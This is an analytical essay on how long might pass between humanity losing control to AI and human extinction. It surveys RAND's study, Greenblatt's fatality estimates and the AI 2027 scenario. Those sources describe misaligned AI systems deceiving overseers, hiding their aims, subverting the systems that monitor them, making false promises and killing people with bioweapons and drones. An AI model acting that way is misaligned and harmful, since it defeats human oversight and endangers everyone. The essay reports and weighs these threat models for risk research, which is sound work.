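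AI systems' dependence on people also would not stop people from causing human extinction. If people did cause it, the number of robots in the world would determine only whether the machines kept running afterwards.

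## What could kill every human, and how long it would take

A disaster that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave about 800,000 people alive, roughly the population of San Francisco, scattered across the world. Today's population would have to halve about 13 times to reach that number, and nearly 20 more times to reach one person. Counted in halvings, the disaster would be only 40% of the way to extinction.

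*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats extinction separately from catastrophe. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why people would fail to stop the disaster and why nobody anywhere would survive or adapt to it.

### Why there are usually survivors

Even the worst epidemics have left people alive. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) cite estimates that influenza killed 1–5% of the world's population in 1918, and that diseases from Europe killed 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas. They know of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction.

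One reason is immunity. When Australia released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control its rabbits, it at first killed more than 99% of those it infected. But the survivors bred, their descendants were more resistant, milder strains of the virus spread, and Australia still has plenty of rabbits. People breed much more slowly, though, and an engineered disease might leave fewer survivors.

Distance also helps people survive. According to *No Place to Hide?*, a study of how well different regions could withstand global catastrophes, large islands such as New Zealand can close their borders and have a climate moderated by the ocean, but they might soon run short of imported fuel and medicine. Climate models cited in *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* suggest that a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight, might also affect Southern Hemisphere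 islands less. Submarine crews and the staff of Antarctic research stations already spend months cut off from everyone else. Such shelters protect people only from dangers that end before their food runs out.

The researcher Luisa Rodriguez studied whether a collapse of civilisation would lead fairly directly to extinction, and called her work a first step. 80,000 Hours' *Civilisation resilience* reports that she thinks humanity would be about 90–97% likely to recover eventually even if a nuclear war and the nuclear winter after it killed 90–99.99% of people. Her main reason is that survivors would live in many separate groups, so whatever killed one group might spare another.

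If there were 1,000 such groups, each with only a 1% chance of surviving, and their fates were independent, the chance that all of them died would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. But an enemy that was looking for survivors would remove much of that independence. A method that found one hidden group would probably find others, and the enemy would already know about refuges such as New Zealand. Rodriguez's estimate is a poor guide to this kind of attack because it is about nuclear winter, in which nothing is hunting the survivors.

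### RAND's study of extinction by AI

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, and two colleagues asked whether an AI that tried to kill everyone could succeed. They left aside whether it would try. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, they started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too dispersed. They then tried to prove themselves wrong with three kinds of threat. Vermeer summarises the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

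According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the RAND team found "no plausible way" for AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, there would be too few to target everyone or to contaminate all the farmland, and the nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.

They could not rule out extinction from an engineered pandemic. The main obstacle was again killing the last survivors, because communities would isolate themselves and the AI would have to reach every community. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species.

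Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction either, since people could move, to the poles if necessary. But someone who deliberately heated the planet with much more potent greenhouse gases could in principle make all of it uninhabitable. The team called this a "true extinction threat", although they were unsure what AI would contribute. They also noted that an attacker could combine methods, and a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

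Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people.

The last of these is self-sufficiency. The AI would need it because it would still have to find survivors after society collapsed. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the reasoning of one sceptic, who expects superintelligence to arrive before self-sufficiency. On this view, an AI that wrecked civilisation would stop running while some people were still alive.

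In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objects that the RAND study overlooks loss of control. Taking power requires far fewer deaths than extinction does. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about 1,150 people, or roughly one in 8,000 of the country's population. The group argues that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

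This objection is a good one, because an AI in irrecoverable control would have little need to hide anything and would probably already control the physical systems. Two of RAND's four requirements would then not be much of an obstacle. Whether the AI would have any reason to kill people is a separate question.

Vermeer also writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, but his team examined only three threats. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe another possibility, in which an AI that is indifferent to human survival kills people by altering the Earth's environment on a large scale for its own purposes.

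### Extinction with and without an AI takeover

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort events that kill all or almost all humans into five classes by who intended the deaths: states, other institutions, individuals, an AI or no one. They tell a story for each class, and in two of the stories people lose control before most of the deaths.

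In the unintentional story, robots gain legal rights, take nearly all the jobs and come to outnumber human voters. Farmland earns more under solar panels than under crops, so farming ends and most of the remaining people starve within a few years. Humans lose control long before then, mostly through lawful steps.

In the story of intentional killing by AI, two AI systems take over openly. They seize the internet and many of the world's robots, then win a global war with the help of people who side with them. The survivors lead pleasant lives while the AI systems quietly build an economy that can run without people. When that economy is ready, the AI systems use the survivors as raw material.

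No AI has to take over in the other three stories. In one, two countries program their drones to retaliate automatically, and a single border violation sets off a chain of counterattacks. In another, a robotics company at war with its own government releases a disease after vaccinating its staff. In the third, terrorists who want humanity to end use simulated worlds to prepare an attack.

Literal extinction is less likely in the first two of these cases because states and companies want their own people to survive. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, the drone war kills "almost all humans" and the disease kills "most". Only someone who wanted humanity to end would have a reason to kill the survivors. Such people are rare, but ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins mention Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with a near-apocalyptic ideology that tried to weaponise anthrax and carried out nerve agent attacks.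 Experts disagree widely about the risk from engineered diseases. Ord put it as high as 1 in 30 over the coming century, though his estimate covers existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction. Two other researchers called the chance of full extinction "extremely low".

The drone war also could happen only if leaders had given up decisions they now make themselves. Researchers at RAND concluded in 2025 that AI was unlikely to trigger a major war directly, partly because leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them. Automatic retaliation would remove that safeguard. If nobody could call off the drones, people might lose control during the war, a few weeks before most of them died.

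Because the classes depend on intent, they don't correspond exactly to whether AI has taken over. If scientists destroyed the world with an experiment that an obedient AI had designed, the deaths would be unintentional, but humans would not have lost control of AI beforehand.

### Days, years or generations

The table gives rough orders of magnitude for how long different causes would take once they had begun.

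| Cause | Most deaths | Last death | Time to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with weapons or an engineered disease | Days to months | Years, unless the attack reaches everyone | Very little, except for those who can isolate themselves |
| Famine after a nuclear war | Several years | Perhaps never | Some, to ration food and find substitutes |
| Search for the survivors of an earlier disaster | Already past | Months to decades | Some, to hide or move |
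| Industry that takes over land or heats the planet | Years to decades | Decades | Plenty, if people still have the power to stop it |
| An end to all births | About 50 years | About 120 years | Decades |

Famine could kill an enormous number of people without killing everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a model in which more than five billion people could die after a war between Russia and the United States, though another team expects less soot and a milder outcome.

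A search for survivors would slow down if each one were harder to find than the last. If the searchers found half of the remaining people every month, a search for 800,000 survivors would take about 20 months. If each halving took six months, it would take about ten years.

Industry could quickly displace people from their habitat. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If an automated economy doubled its energy use every year, as output does in Binder's cautious case, and got the extra energy from nuclear fusion, its waste heat would equal a tenth of the absorbed sunlight after nine or ten years. That is about six times the heating effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, and the doubling alone would probably warm the planet by 2.5–4 °C. Solar power would add much less heat, but it would compete with farming for land.

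Critch and Tsimerman leave out falling births because they are less abrupt. If births stopped completely, the youngest people alive might live for more than a century. But after about 50 years hardly any women would be young enough to have children, and without new reproductive technology it would be too late to save the species. Low birth rates would take far longer to cause extinction. If women had one child each on average, every generation would be about half the size of the one before, and the population would take some 33 generations, or a thousand years, to fall from eight billion to one.

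A slow cause is easier to stop only for people who can still act. A government that controls its territory can ban a factory or protect farmland. In Critch and Tsimerman's unintentional story, people see agriculture disappearing and protest, but they have no economic or political power, and the robots kill those who turn violent. A twenty-year delay might still help people in that position hide or strike a bargain, but it wouldn't give them back control.

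The killing also accounts for only part of the interval between loss of control and extinction. If AI systems took control and waited fifteen years before releasing a disease, the interval would be at least fifteen years, however fast the disease spread.

### Methods that nobody has listed

People who expect superintelligence often reply that lists like RAND's are irrelevant, because a system far more capable than any human would find faster ways to kill everyone than a study could list. They compare this to chess, where a beginner can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without being able to predict the moves. The Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods.

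The history of technology partly supports this. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think the greatest direct risk of human extinction plausibly comes from technologies nobody has developed yet. In 2024, for example, leading biologists called for a halt to research towards "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in existing life, because such organisms might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Many earlier lists of extinction risks would have left out mirror bacteria.

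In the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh calls the argument a catch-22, since only a superintelligence could say what a superintelligence would do. He ranks this scenario as the least probable of five. He also warns against confusing intelligence with power, arguing that an AI trying to cover the planet with factories would need planning permission and that activists would block the bulldozers. This assumes that courts and police still answer to people, so it is a better argument against takeover than against extinction afterwards.

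Walsh is right that the argument leaves out the method. *On thinking about AI risks concretely* makes a similar complaint, that such reasoning shows catastrophe is conceivable without explaining how AI systems would kill people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* includes a model of sudden loss of control whose final step is simply that a misaligned and competent AI carries out plans that lead to extinction.

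The chess comparison is also weaker than it looks. Grandmasters routinely beat beginners quickly, but nobody knows whether there is a quick way to kill eight billion people spread over every continent. An AI, however intelligent, could find one only if physics allows it, and anything lethal would still have to be made and reach its victims.

The argument does show that extinction wouldn't necessarily be slow just because the known methods are. Hunting down survivors might take years, but an AI might find a method that doesn't require it. Still, someone who predicts that everyone will die within a day needs a reason to think that a method that fast exists, and that the AI could prepare it before people noticed.

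## Whether AI systems in control would let people live

An AI in irrecoverable control might be able to kill everyone but have no reason to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, think it would have several reasons. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, every person on Earth will die. They consider death overwhelmingly more likely than survival, but not certain. In the book's online supplement, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they compare the title to telling a friend who is about to drink poison that it will kill them, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save them.

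### Why an indifferent AI would kill people

Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Neither he nor Yudkowsky expects the AI to hate anyone. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) repeats the book's comparison with orangutans. Most people wish orangutans well, yet people keep destroying their forests for the land.

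People need air, water, food and sunlight, and MIRI points out that an AI could use the same matter and energy for almost any other goal. Soares argues in the essay *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI would not leave the Earth alone just because the universe is enormous and it could mine asteroids, since it could do both. It would take whatever yielded more energy than collecting it used, and plants and animals contain a good deal of energy. If AI systems surrounded the Sun with collectors to capture its light, the Earth would freeze even if they never touched it.

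People might also be a threat to the AI, because having built one superintelligence, they could build another with different goals that might be strong enough to compete with it. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than monitoring them well enough to stop them. This is a good reason for an AI to kill people when it has only just won, but it weakens once the AI's position is secure. A commenter on the essay replied that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every living person using few resources compared with those needed to keep that person alive.

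Finally, industry could make the Earth uninhabitable. MIRI thinks self-replicating machinery could do this within a few months through its waste and heat. In an economy that doubled annually, waste heat would take nine or ten years to have this effect. For it to happen in four months, output would have to double about every 13 days, which microscopic machines that copied themselves might manage but ordinary factories could not. Ten years of heating would also kill people who had no power to stop it, so the argument does not depend on speed.

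Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book relies on parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, says the book does not settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could defeat humanity, or what will happen before superintelligence arrives. None of these points addresses whether an AI that had already won would let people live. That depends almost entirely on whether the AI is indifferent to people. Soares's essay explains only why an indifferent AI would kill people, and he acknowledges that the wider case needs a further argument that AI won't care about them.

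### What it would cost to spare people

Ryan Greenblatt has made the most detailed case against the view that extinction would be nearly certain. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he agrees that if AI systems had all the power and no motive to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But he thinks even a very small motive might be enough to prevent this, because sparing people would take so few of the AI systems' resources.

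The main cost would be delay. AI systems that wanted people to live would have to move them into shelters before doing anything that made the Earth uninhabitable. Greenblatt thinks this would hold up their expansion by less than a year, and probably by less than a month. A delay has a price because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach. A spacecraft that left today at almost the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now about 16 billion light years away, and each year of waiting shortens that distance by about one light year. Volume depends on the cube of distance, so the share of reachable space that a year's delay would lose is about

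3 × (1 / 16,000,000,000) ≈ 0.2 billionths

A month's delay would lose a twelfth of that. This agrees with Greenblatt's estimate of well under a billionth of the resources AI systems could eventually obtain.

Christiano made a similar argument in a comment on Soares's essay. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thinks most societies would spend far more than that on things like treating fictional characters well or respecting gods that people are fairly sure don't exist.

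An AI with a motive this small might still boil the oceans and keep people alive only in shelters, or scan their brains and run them as software. Greenblatt thinks that preserving the Earth would take more resources than sheltering people, but probably still less than a billionth of what the AI had, while keeping people only as software might take a trillionth. A very small motive also wouldn't protect people during the takeover itself, when killing them might determine whether the AI wins.

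Training might give AI systems a motive to let people live. Even people who care mainly about the size of the future probably wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy, and some of that restraint might carry over to systems that learned from human writing. The other possible source is trade. AI systems might meet aliens who would give them something in return for having kept humanity alive. More speculatively, they might engage in "acausal trade", in which two parties who can never communicate each do something for the other because each predicts that the other will do the same.

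### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt's figures all assume that misaligned AI systems have already seized effectively all power. He thinks they would be about 85% likely to have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and that such a motive would be enough about 80% of the time, which gives roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and works. He raises the odds of survival slightly to allow for a much stronger motive, or for AI systems that don't want to expand quickly. He ends up with a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

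AI systems might also kill people, or alter them so drastically that it amounted to killing them, because training had given the systems strange preferences about humans. They might also kill people to take or keep power.

| Cause of human extinction | Chance, given a takeover |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| Active motives to kill or alter people | 4% |
| The takeover itself | 5% |
| Total | about 25% |

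In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects 35% of people to die on average. The expected share of humanity that dies is therefore

25% + (75% × 35%) ≈ 51%

or about half of everyone alive.

Greenblatt counts human extinction only if the takeover causes it within 300 years. His 25% estimate covers both an attack that kills everyone in a month and a decline that lasts two centuries, so it is not a forecast of the time between takeover and extinction.

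He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, and his numbers have changed several times. Earlier, in a comment on Soares's essay, he put the chance of literal extinction after a takeover at about a third, then lowered his estimate to a 20% chance that more than 99% of people would die. In the LessWrong discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he later became more pessimistic about industrial expansion, giving a 35% chance that it would kill more than half of humanity, and about a 25% chance of something like extinction.

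The 85% figure matters most, and it depends heavily on trade. In the same discussion, Greenblatt gave a 35% chance that AI systems would care enough about people for their own sake. He gave a 75% chance that trade would provide enough incentive, provided that the systems cared about acausal trade and nobody offered them more to do something else. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − (0.65 × 0.25), or 84%. But he agrees that they are correlated, and the conditions on the 75% might not hold, so these later figures imply a chance somewhat below 85%.

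Relying so heavily on trade with beings nobody has met is also uncomfortable. Even if they exist, they might not pay for living people. One commenter argued that an AI would do better to store scans of people's brains, which it could sell to a wider range of buyers and use to recreate people on request. The people scanned would stay dead if no buyer came.

### Concern that does not save anyone

Soares thinks that getting an AI to care about people even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. The supplement's *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* adds that an AI's other preferences would probably distort any concern it did have. People who want to preserve nature might still get rid of mosquitoes that kill children. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise want to change people in some ways. Or it might decide that all animals count almost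 equally, and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

These examples are stronger evidence that people would be badly off than that they would die. In some of the others, the AI builds people a small world that fulfils their cruel wishes along with their kind ones, or governs them for ever by the values of the 2020s. Those would be terrible losses, but people would survive. Greenblatt's argument requires only that the AI want to leave people alive and recognisably themselves, not that it want them to flourish. That is still a fairly specific thing to want, but less specific than a good future for them.

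An AI might also care slightly about people and never act on it. A commenter on Greenblatt's post compared this to someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents, and who buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Some 20 billion galaxies are within reach, and a year's delay would put about four of them, each with perhaps a hundred billion stars, out of reach. An AI that valued humanity's survival as much as one galaxy would not wait a year to save people, though it might wait a month, which would lose it only a third of a galaxy.

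Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of concern, in which an AI would give up a billionth of its resources no matter how much it had. People often behave like this, but the commenter thought it was a human quirk that a superintelligence would be unlikely to share. Neither has much evidence, since nobody has seen how a superintelligence would weigh a small preference against a galaxy's worth of resources.

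Greenblatt lists other ways a small motive could fail. An impatient AI might care far more about losing a month now than about losing a billionth of the distant future, although such an AI would also have less reason to take over and more reason to accept a deal. An AI could also never get around to acting on the motive, just as human organisations are very bad at pursuing tiny aims that need few resources but are unrelated to the rest of their work.

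Competition between AI systems is a more serious problem, and Christiano considered it the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A delay that would barely set back AI systems as a group could be ruinous for one of them. Suppose two rivals have equally large industries that double every four months. If one pauses for a month to move people to safety, it will have 16% less industry than the other when it resumes, and it might lose a war as a result.

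The rivals could avoid this by agreeing to pause together. In *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems might be very good at making agreements, because they could inspect one another's minds or jointly build a successor they all trusted. They use this to explain how AI systems could respect one another's property while taking everything that belongs to people, just as a farmer can take a hen's eggs without getting a reputation as a thief. But systems that coordinate this well could also easily agree on a short pause, if any of them cared enough to ask for one. The danger from competition is therefore greatest if AI systems are worse at coordinating than Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

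### All or few

John Clark Levin agrees with parts of Greenblatt's approach, but in a 2026 reply on LessWrong he argued that a superintelligence that took over would probably kill either nearly everyone or very few people.

Levin's first reason is that people would fight back. If the oceans were about to boil, they would resist desperately, and either they would defeat the AI or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. He also argues that societies tend to fail suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths in a pandemic low until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. Of the fatal ones, about half kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles would kill around half the passengers.

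Levin also doubts that a misaligned AI would carefully work out how many galaxies it could do without. He says that when today's systems defy people, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinating, psychotic or malicious persona. A superintelligence that behaved like that might kill everyone even if it lost a great deal by doing so.

His estimates for all possible futures are:

- 29% for extinction, or for a tiny fraction of humanity surviving in zoo-like conditions
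- 8% for a superintelligence killing between 1% and 99% of people
- 63% for it killing less than 1%.

These figures are not conditional on a takeover, whereas Greenblatt's are. The 63% includes futures in which people keep control, so it doesn't mean that Levin expects most takeovers to be almost bloodless. If a takeover does happen, he expects about 89% of people to die. The two sets of figures fit together if takeovers happen in exactly the 37% of futures covered by the first two estimates, and if half of humanity dies on average in the middle group:

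(29 + 8 × 0.5) / 37 ≈ 89%

On that reading, no takeover leaves nearly everyone alive, which is much of what Greenblatt disputes. His average of 35% deaths in the cases without extinction could come from a mix of takeovers that kill most people and takeovers that kill hardly anyone. The two therefore disagree more about how often AI systems in control would spare people than about whether outcomes between those extremes are likely.

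Levin's argument about resistance is strongest for a sudden takeover. If AI systems had gradually come to run the armies, the police and the power grid, people might be unable to resist by the time the oceans began to warm. Defeat also doesn't always lead to extermination, since armies usually accept a surrender when that is easier than fighting on. And going from killing most people to killing everyone would be much harder than on an airliner, because humanity isn't all in one place.

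Commenters on Greenblatt's post disagreed about whether history is reassuring here. Greenblatt pointed out that coups tend to kill surprisingly few people, partly because a massacre would provoke more resistance. Others replied that coup leaders need a population to rule and foreigners to trade with, while a self-sufficient AI would need neither. That difference is real, but an AI that could still lose would have reason to avoid provoking people, whether or not it wanted to rule them, so it might do better to build up power quietly.

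### Useful for a while

AI systems that were not yet self-sufficient would have to keep some workers alive. Greenblatt mentions that killing fewer people could also help an AI keep its human supporters during a transitional period. An AI that relied on officials or soldiers, for example, would have trouble keeping their support if it killed their families.

Some researchers hope to make this kind of usefulness last. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in the Virginia Law Review that governments should give AI systems certain legal rights, including the right to bring tort claims. People and AI systems could then make many small deals that benefit both, and each side would gain more in the long run by continuing to trade than by fighting.

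Trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. Under the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, the stronger party still gains by concentrating on what it does best and buying the rest. But MIRI objects that these gains don't protect the weaker party when the stronger one would gain more by taking its resources. Suppose a person's work is worth 10 units a year to an AI, but the land and energy that keep the person alive would be worth 15 if used for computing. The AI would then gain 5 units a year by letting the person die. MIRI compares this to what happened to horses when people began to drive cars.

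Yudkowsky and Soares also reject making a deal with an AI while people are still more powerful than it is. In *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, they argue that an AI which agreed to share the future in exchange for being allowed to grow would probably not value promises for their own sake, and that once it was powerful enough, nobody could force it to keep its side of the deal.

People's usefulness to AI systems would therefore tend to postpone deaths rather than prevent them, but the timing could still help. People would be most useful while the systems were relatively weak, which is also when the systems would gain most from killing potential enemies. By the time machines could replace every worker and ally, the systems might have so much industry that sheltering eight billion people would use almost none of it. Whether they sheltered people would then depend on the small motives that Greenblatt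 and his critics disagree about.

### Whether the disagreement matters

Greenblatt thinks moderate disagreements about how deadly an AI takeover would be should hardly change what anyone does. On most worldviews, he says, it shouldn't matter much whether a takeover would kill 25% or 90% of people in expectation, or whether the chance of extinction is 10% or 90%, because either way humanity would lose control and probably most of the value of its future. Levin agrees. Soares in effect agrees too, saying that whether people end up dead or in an alien zoo matters little compared with losing everything they could have done with the universe.

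That argument is convincing to someone who cares mostly about the long-term future. But another commenter on Soares's essay objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. For them, the share of people who die is almost all that matters.

The share of people a takeover would kill could change whether someone who counts only people now alive supports delaying AI. Suppose a year's delay would reduce the chance of a takeover by one percentage point, but would also postpone medical advances that could have saved 40 million lives that year. If a takeover would kill 25% of people, the delay would save 20 million lives in expectation, fewer than the 40 million lost, so this person would oppose it. If a takeover would kill 90%, the delay would save 72 million, so they would support it. If the delay reduced the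 risk by five points instead, it would save more lives than were lost in both cases, so Greenblatt's claim may hold even for this person when a policy reduces the risk a lot.

The disagreement could also affect how people behaved during a takeover. People sure that a victorious AI would kill them would have nothing to lose by fighting on, even with nuclear weapons, while those who expected it to spare them might surrender when they still had a chance of winning. A misaligned AI would therefore have good reason to promise to spare people, whether or not it meant to keep the promise.

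## How far apart the two dates fall in scenarios and forecasts

AI systems that meant to kill everyone and carry on afterwards could not do it on the day they took control unless they were already prepared. They would need enough power to defeat any resistance once the killing began, an economy that ran without people, and a weapon that could reach everybody. Call the dates on which they had these things *P*, *S* and *W*. If the systems then chose to wait for a further time *D*, deliberate extinction would come no earlier than

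*E* = max(*P*, *S*, *W*) + *D*

If *L* is the date of irrecoverable loss of control, the interval between the two dates is at least *E* − *L*. It would be longer if the last survivors were hard to find.

*P* can come after *L*. People who would never switch off an AI that was making them rich might still fight one that had begun to kill them. There could therefore be some time when nobody would correct the AI but a war could still stop it.

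### Fast software and slow factories

The dates in this table are made up, to show how the parts of the formula interact.

| | Loss of control | Power secured | Self-sufficiency | Lethal means | Chosen delay | Earliest extinction | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow software | 2040 | 2040 | 2043 | 2041 | none | 2043 | 3 years |
| Fast software | 2030 | 2031 | 2038 | 2031 | none | 2038 | 8 years |
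| Fast software, cautious AI | 2030 | 2031 | 2038 | 2031 | 3 years | 2041 | 11 years |
| Robots first | 2045 | 2045 | 2044 | 2043 | none | 2045 | none |

If software advances quickly, people lose control ten years earlier than if it advances slowly, but the earliest date of extinction is only five years earlier. Better software can design better robots, but somebody still has to build the robots, chip factories and power stations. Rapid software progress would therefore leave people less time to prevent a loss of control and probably more time alive after it.

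A slow takeoff doesn't guarantee a long interval between the two dates. In the "robots first" case, people automate the whole economy while they are still in charge, so the AI systems already have everything they need when people lose control, and the interval can shrink to nothing.

The gap between loss of control and extinction never ends if the AI systems do not aim to kill people and their industry leaves people room to live. The formula also leaves out some routes to extinction. An AI's factories might poison the planet as a side effect, which would not depend on the AI waiting for anything, and a cornered AI might attack before it was ready.

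### The race ending of *AI 2027*

The best-known scenario that dates both events is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025). It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, month by month. Its two endings branch from a single decision in October 2027.

By then OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, an AI that does AI research better than any human. Agent-4 is misaligned. OpenBrain's safety researchers suspect this and want to stop using it, but their evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is only two months behind. A whistleblower leaks their memo to the press, and the government sets up a joint committee with the company. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

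Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. By December, Agent-5 is advising cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress. It could plausibly attempt a coup at once, but people might still manage to "pull the plug", so it prefers to gain their trust. AI 2027 says this was probably the last month in which people had "any plausible chance of exercising control over their own future".

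The next two years are prosperous. In 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI plans the factories and ordinary regulations don't apply. Displaced workers take well-paid jobs there, following Agent-5's instructions on smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries end their arms race and replace their AI systems with a shared one, Consensus-1. It carries out a bargain between two misaligned systems, though people believe it serves both nations. Most diseases become curable, poverty ends, and people without work live on a luxurious basic income.

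By early 2030, robots and factories have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. They spread around people for about three months. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 uses biological weapons to kill most of humanity within hours, and drones hunt down the survivors.

The interval is therefore about two and a half years. Building the robots and removing the Chinese rival take time, and Consensus-1 also waits longer than it has to because it wants to be very sure of success. Developing the lethal means probably accounts for little of the interval, since Agent-4 already has extreme ability in biological weapons according to the leaked evaluations from 2027.

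### Why the AI waits

Eli Lifland, one of the authors, discussed the delay in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. In his account, the AI loses very little by waiting. The main danger would be people taking back control, which the AI knows is extremely unlikely. It also wants to be certain that it has a self-sufficient industrial base. A solar flare or an asteroid might be a reason to hurry, but Lifland did not put much weight on distant galaxies becoming unreachable.

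Lifland conceded that it might be slightly odd for an AI to be very confident that people won't take back control but not yet confident in its own industry. It isn't so odd, because these are separate problems. An AI can win over a government with good advice, but it needs working machines to run a chip factory.

The same interview explains why people lose control so early in the story. A misaligned AI that escaped from its developer would have trouble finding enough chips, since the leading companies own most of them, and people might notice and unite against it. If it stayed, it would keep the company's chips and could gain influence over the company's leaders and then over the government, without needing any robots.

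The 2030 date is much less secure than this reasoning. Lifland said he and his co-authors don't feel strongly about the exact number of years and hadn't thought much about the timing. The robot build-up also looks fast. The scenario has a million robots a month being made at the end of 2028, which is more than the highest output of humanoids that Denain and Rivière considered plausible for the end of 2030. However, they assumed human managers, and the scenario's robots come in many shapes. If the build-up took five years longer, the killing would move to 2035, but the last month of human control would still be December 2027.

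The scenario's authors also don't think that a misaligned AI would necessarily kill everyone. Lifland puts the chance below 50%, and says many of them were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. According to the AXRP interview, he agrees with Greenblatt that sparing people would require very little of an AI. So even someone who accepts every step up to December 2027 should treat the deaths in 2030 as one of two about equally likely continuations, not as a forecast.

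The authors would also change OpenBrain's clear lead over its rivals. They gave it that lead because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when they began writing in early 2024, but Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely. If a misaligned AI had aligned rivals of similar strength, it might have to bargain with them, and might achieve many of its goals without taking over the world. If all the rivals were misaligned, they could probably cooperate, depending on how similar their goals were, though Lifland is unsure.

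### The slowdown ending, and a later date for losing control

In the other ending, OpenBrain goes back to a less capable model and brings in outside researchers. According to the summary of *AI 2027*, together they switch to a design whose written reasoning people can read, which lets them catch misalignment as it develops. They then build a superintelligence that serves a committee of company leaders and government officials. China's superintelligence is misaligned but weaker, and it agrees to cooperate in return for a share of resources in deep space.

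In this ending, humanity neither dies out nor loses control to AI, so there is no interval between the two dates. But the committee has power over everyone's fate, so almost everyone loses any real say, and things go well largely because the committee chooses to use its power well. The ending is meant to show how people might most plausibly stay in charge after the same bad start, not to recommend this course.

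Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, dated the loss of control to 2028 in a 2025 commentary on the scenario. The story could support either 2027 or 2028. December 2027 is the last month in which people still have a plausible chance, but Agent-5 does not completely subvert the systems that monitor it until mid-2028, and even then it nominally needs permission for high-level decisions. The killing happens in mid-2030, so a loss of control in 2028 would come one and a half to two and a half years earlier.

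### What the authors have changed since

The authors' most likely year for AI that matches human experts was 2027, and their median estimates were somewhat later. Since then they have published regular updates, mostly about a milestone they call Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that a leading developer would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. In the first three months of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

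In August the group added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and that Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. In the scenario, eleven months pass between the first automated coder and the last plausible chance of control. With the same gap, that chance would end around April 2029.

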